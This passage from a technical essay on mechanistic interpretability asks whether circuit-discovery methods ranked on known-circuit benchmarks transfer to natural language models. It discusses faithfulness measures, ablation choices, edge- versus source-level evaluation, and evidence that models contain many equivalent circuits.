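With edge activation patching excluded, results on the two natural models agreed far better with each other (0.89) than with results on the known circuit. Results on GPT-2 small would therefore have been a better guide to choosing a method for Qwen than results on the known circuit. But this comparison favours the natural models, because both were scored with the same measure. The known circuit was scored with a different one, so we can't tell whether the model or the measure causes the disagreement.

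The results on the 16 semi-synthetic models suggest that the difference in measures explains a good part of the low correlation between the known circuit and the natural models. When AUROC and CMD are both computed on the semi-synthetic models, their rank correlation across the five standard methods is only 0.5, which is about as low.

Comparing CMD with CMD would be fairer, and the published results allow this for EAP and EAP-IG. EAP did worse than EAP-IG on the 16 semi-synthetic models, with a CMD about three times as high (0.168 against 0.054). Averaged over *MIB*'s natural models and tasks, the two were nearly equal, at 0.08 for EAP with corrupted activations and 0.07 for EAP-IG blending inputs. By CPR, this version of EAP did worse than EAP-IG blending inputs in all 11 combinations of model and task. The ranking on known circuits therefore held on natural models, but the difference in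 CMD was much smaller. Two methods are too few to support a broader conclusion, and the two studies used different implementations of EAP-IG.

### How faithfulness scores depend on the test

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that no established method yields unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers therefore have to judge transfer to natural models by measures such as faithfulness, and several choices in the test affect the result.

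One choice is the type of ablation. *MIB* evaluated all circuits with corrupted activations, and circuits discovered with corrupted activations did better than those discovered with means or optimised replacements. *MIB* describes this as expected, because the discovery and the evaluation then resemble each other. On the known circuit, where the score depends only on the edges, corrupted activations did worst. EAP scored 0.73 with them, 0.77 with optimised replacements and 0.78 with means. These differences are small and could be noise. But if corrupted activations do not help EAP find the right edges, part of their advantage on natural models comes from the match with the evaluation.

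The ablation also sets the zero point of the faithfulness scale. In the earlier example, a circuit with m = 2 had a faithfulness of 0.75, because m was 4 for the full model and −4 when every component was corrupted. If mean ablation of every component gave m = 0, and the circuit still had m = 2, its faithfulness would be 2/4, or 0.5. In practice, the circuit's m would also change, because it would receive different activations from the components outside it.

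Another choice is how much weight to give small circuits. CMD is an area measured over the share of edges in the circuit, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recover none of the behaviour at sizes up to 2% and all of it from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.034, which rounds to EAP's score of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. In that model, 2% is about 650 edges, more than most researchers would want to interpret. This may be why EAP looks as good as EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small by CMD, while Bhaskar and colleagues found EAP's circuits with 3.4% of the edges to be very unfaithful.

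The third choice is what to restore when testing a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges the method selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component where the method selected at least one. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so under source-level evaluation, selecting one restores the other 408. On language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A method can therefore look successful on a natural model because the test restores edges the method missed.

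### Doubts about a single answer

A more basic doubt is whether natural models have a single circuit to find for each task. Each InterpBench model has one circuit, and a method succeeds by finding it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* questions the assumption that a natural model has a single stable circuit for each task, and cites other works that also question it, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues.

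The paper's main experiment uses a copying task. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. In each of four conditions, the researchers drew the tokens from a different band of training-data frequency. In a fifth, the control, they sampled tokens by frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands had different edges, but edges that ACDC found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same job. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent subgraphs, and that differences between circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ, including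 between rare and common tokens.

If this is right, the ability to recover one exact set of edges is of limited use on a natural model, where many different sets might work. A method could score a perfect AUROC on InterpBench and still return a different circuit each time it runs on a language model. Conversely, a method that quickly finds a faithful subgraph but chooses arbitrarily among equivalent edges could be useful on language models and lose points on a test that accepts only one answer. This penalty should be less common in semi-synthetic models, because SIIT training removes most of the alternative circuits.

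Other papers raise a simpler objection. *MIB* describes the InterpBench tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* leaves tests on larger, real-world models to future work, with faithfulness as the measure when no ground truth is available. The worst-case argument partly answers these objections, since failure on a simple task is more worrying. But it doesn't help predict success on natural models, because simple tasks are easy for poor methods too.

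Models with known answers can also support a narrower prediction than "this method works on language models". The negative result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raised the question of whether the tests could have detected different mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

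This control makes it less likely that the tests were unable to detect a difference between frequency bands, although a difference in a language model might be much subtler. The control only has to show that the tests can detect a large difference, which is less than a general ranking of methods requires. The ablations are weaker evidence than a built-in circuit because they were done on the finished models.

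Known circuits could help interpret the progress reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The shared task was a competition based on *MIB*, and its circuit track scored submissions by the area under the faithfulness curve. Combining several methods into an ensemble and filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour is unstable were both particularly effective. Either approach could raise the score by finding more of the edges that matter, or by choosing a more faithful subgraph among several that all work. The faithfulness curve does not distinguish these explanations. A higher AUROC on a known circuit would support the first explanation, as long as the gain held on more than one model.
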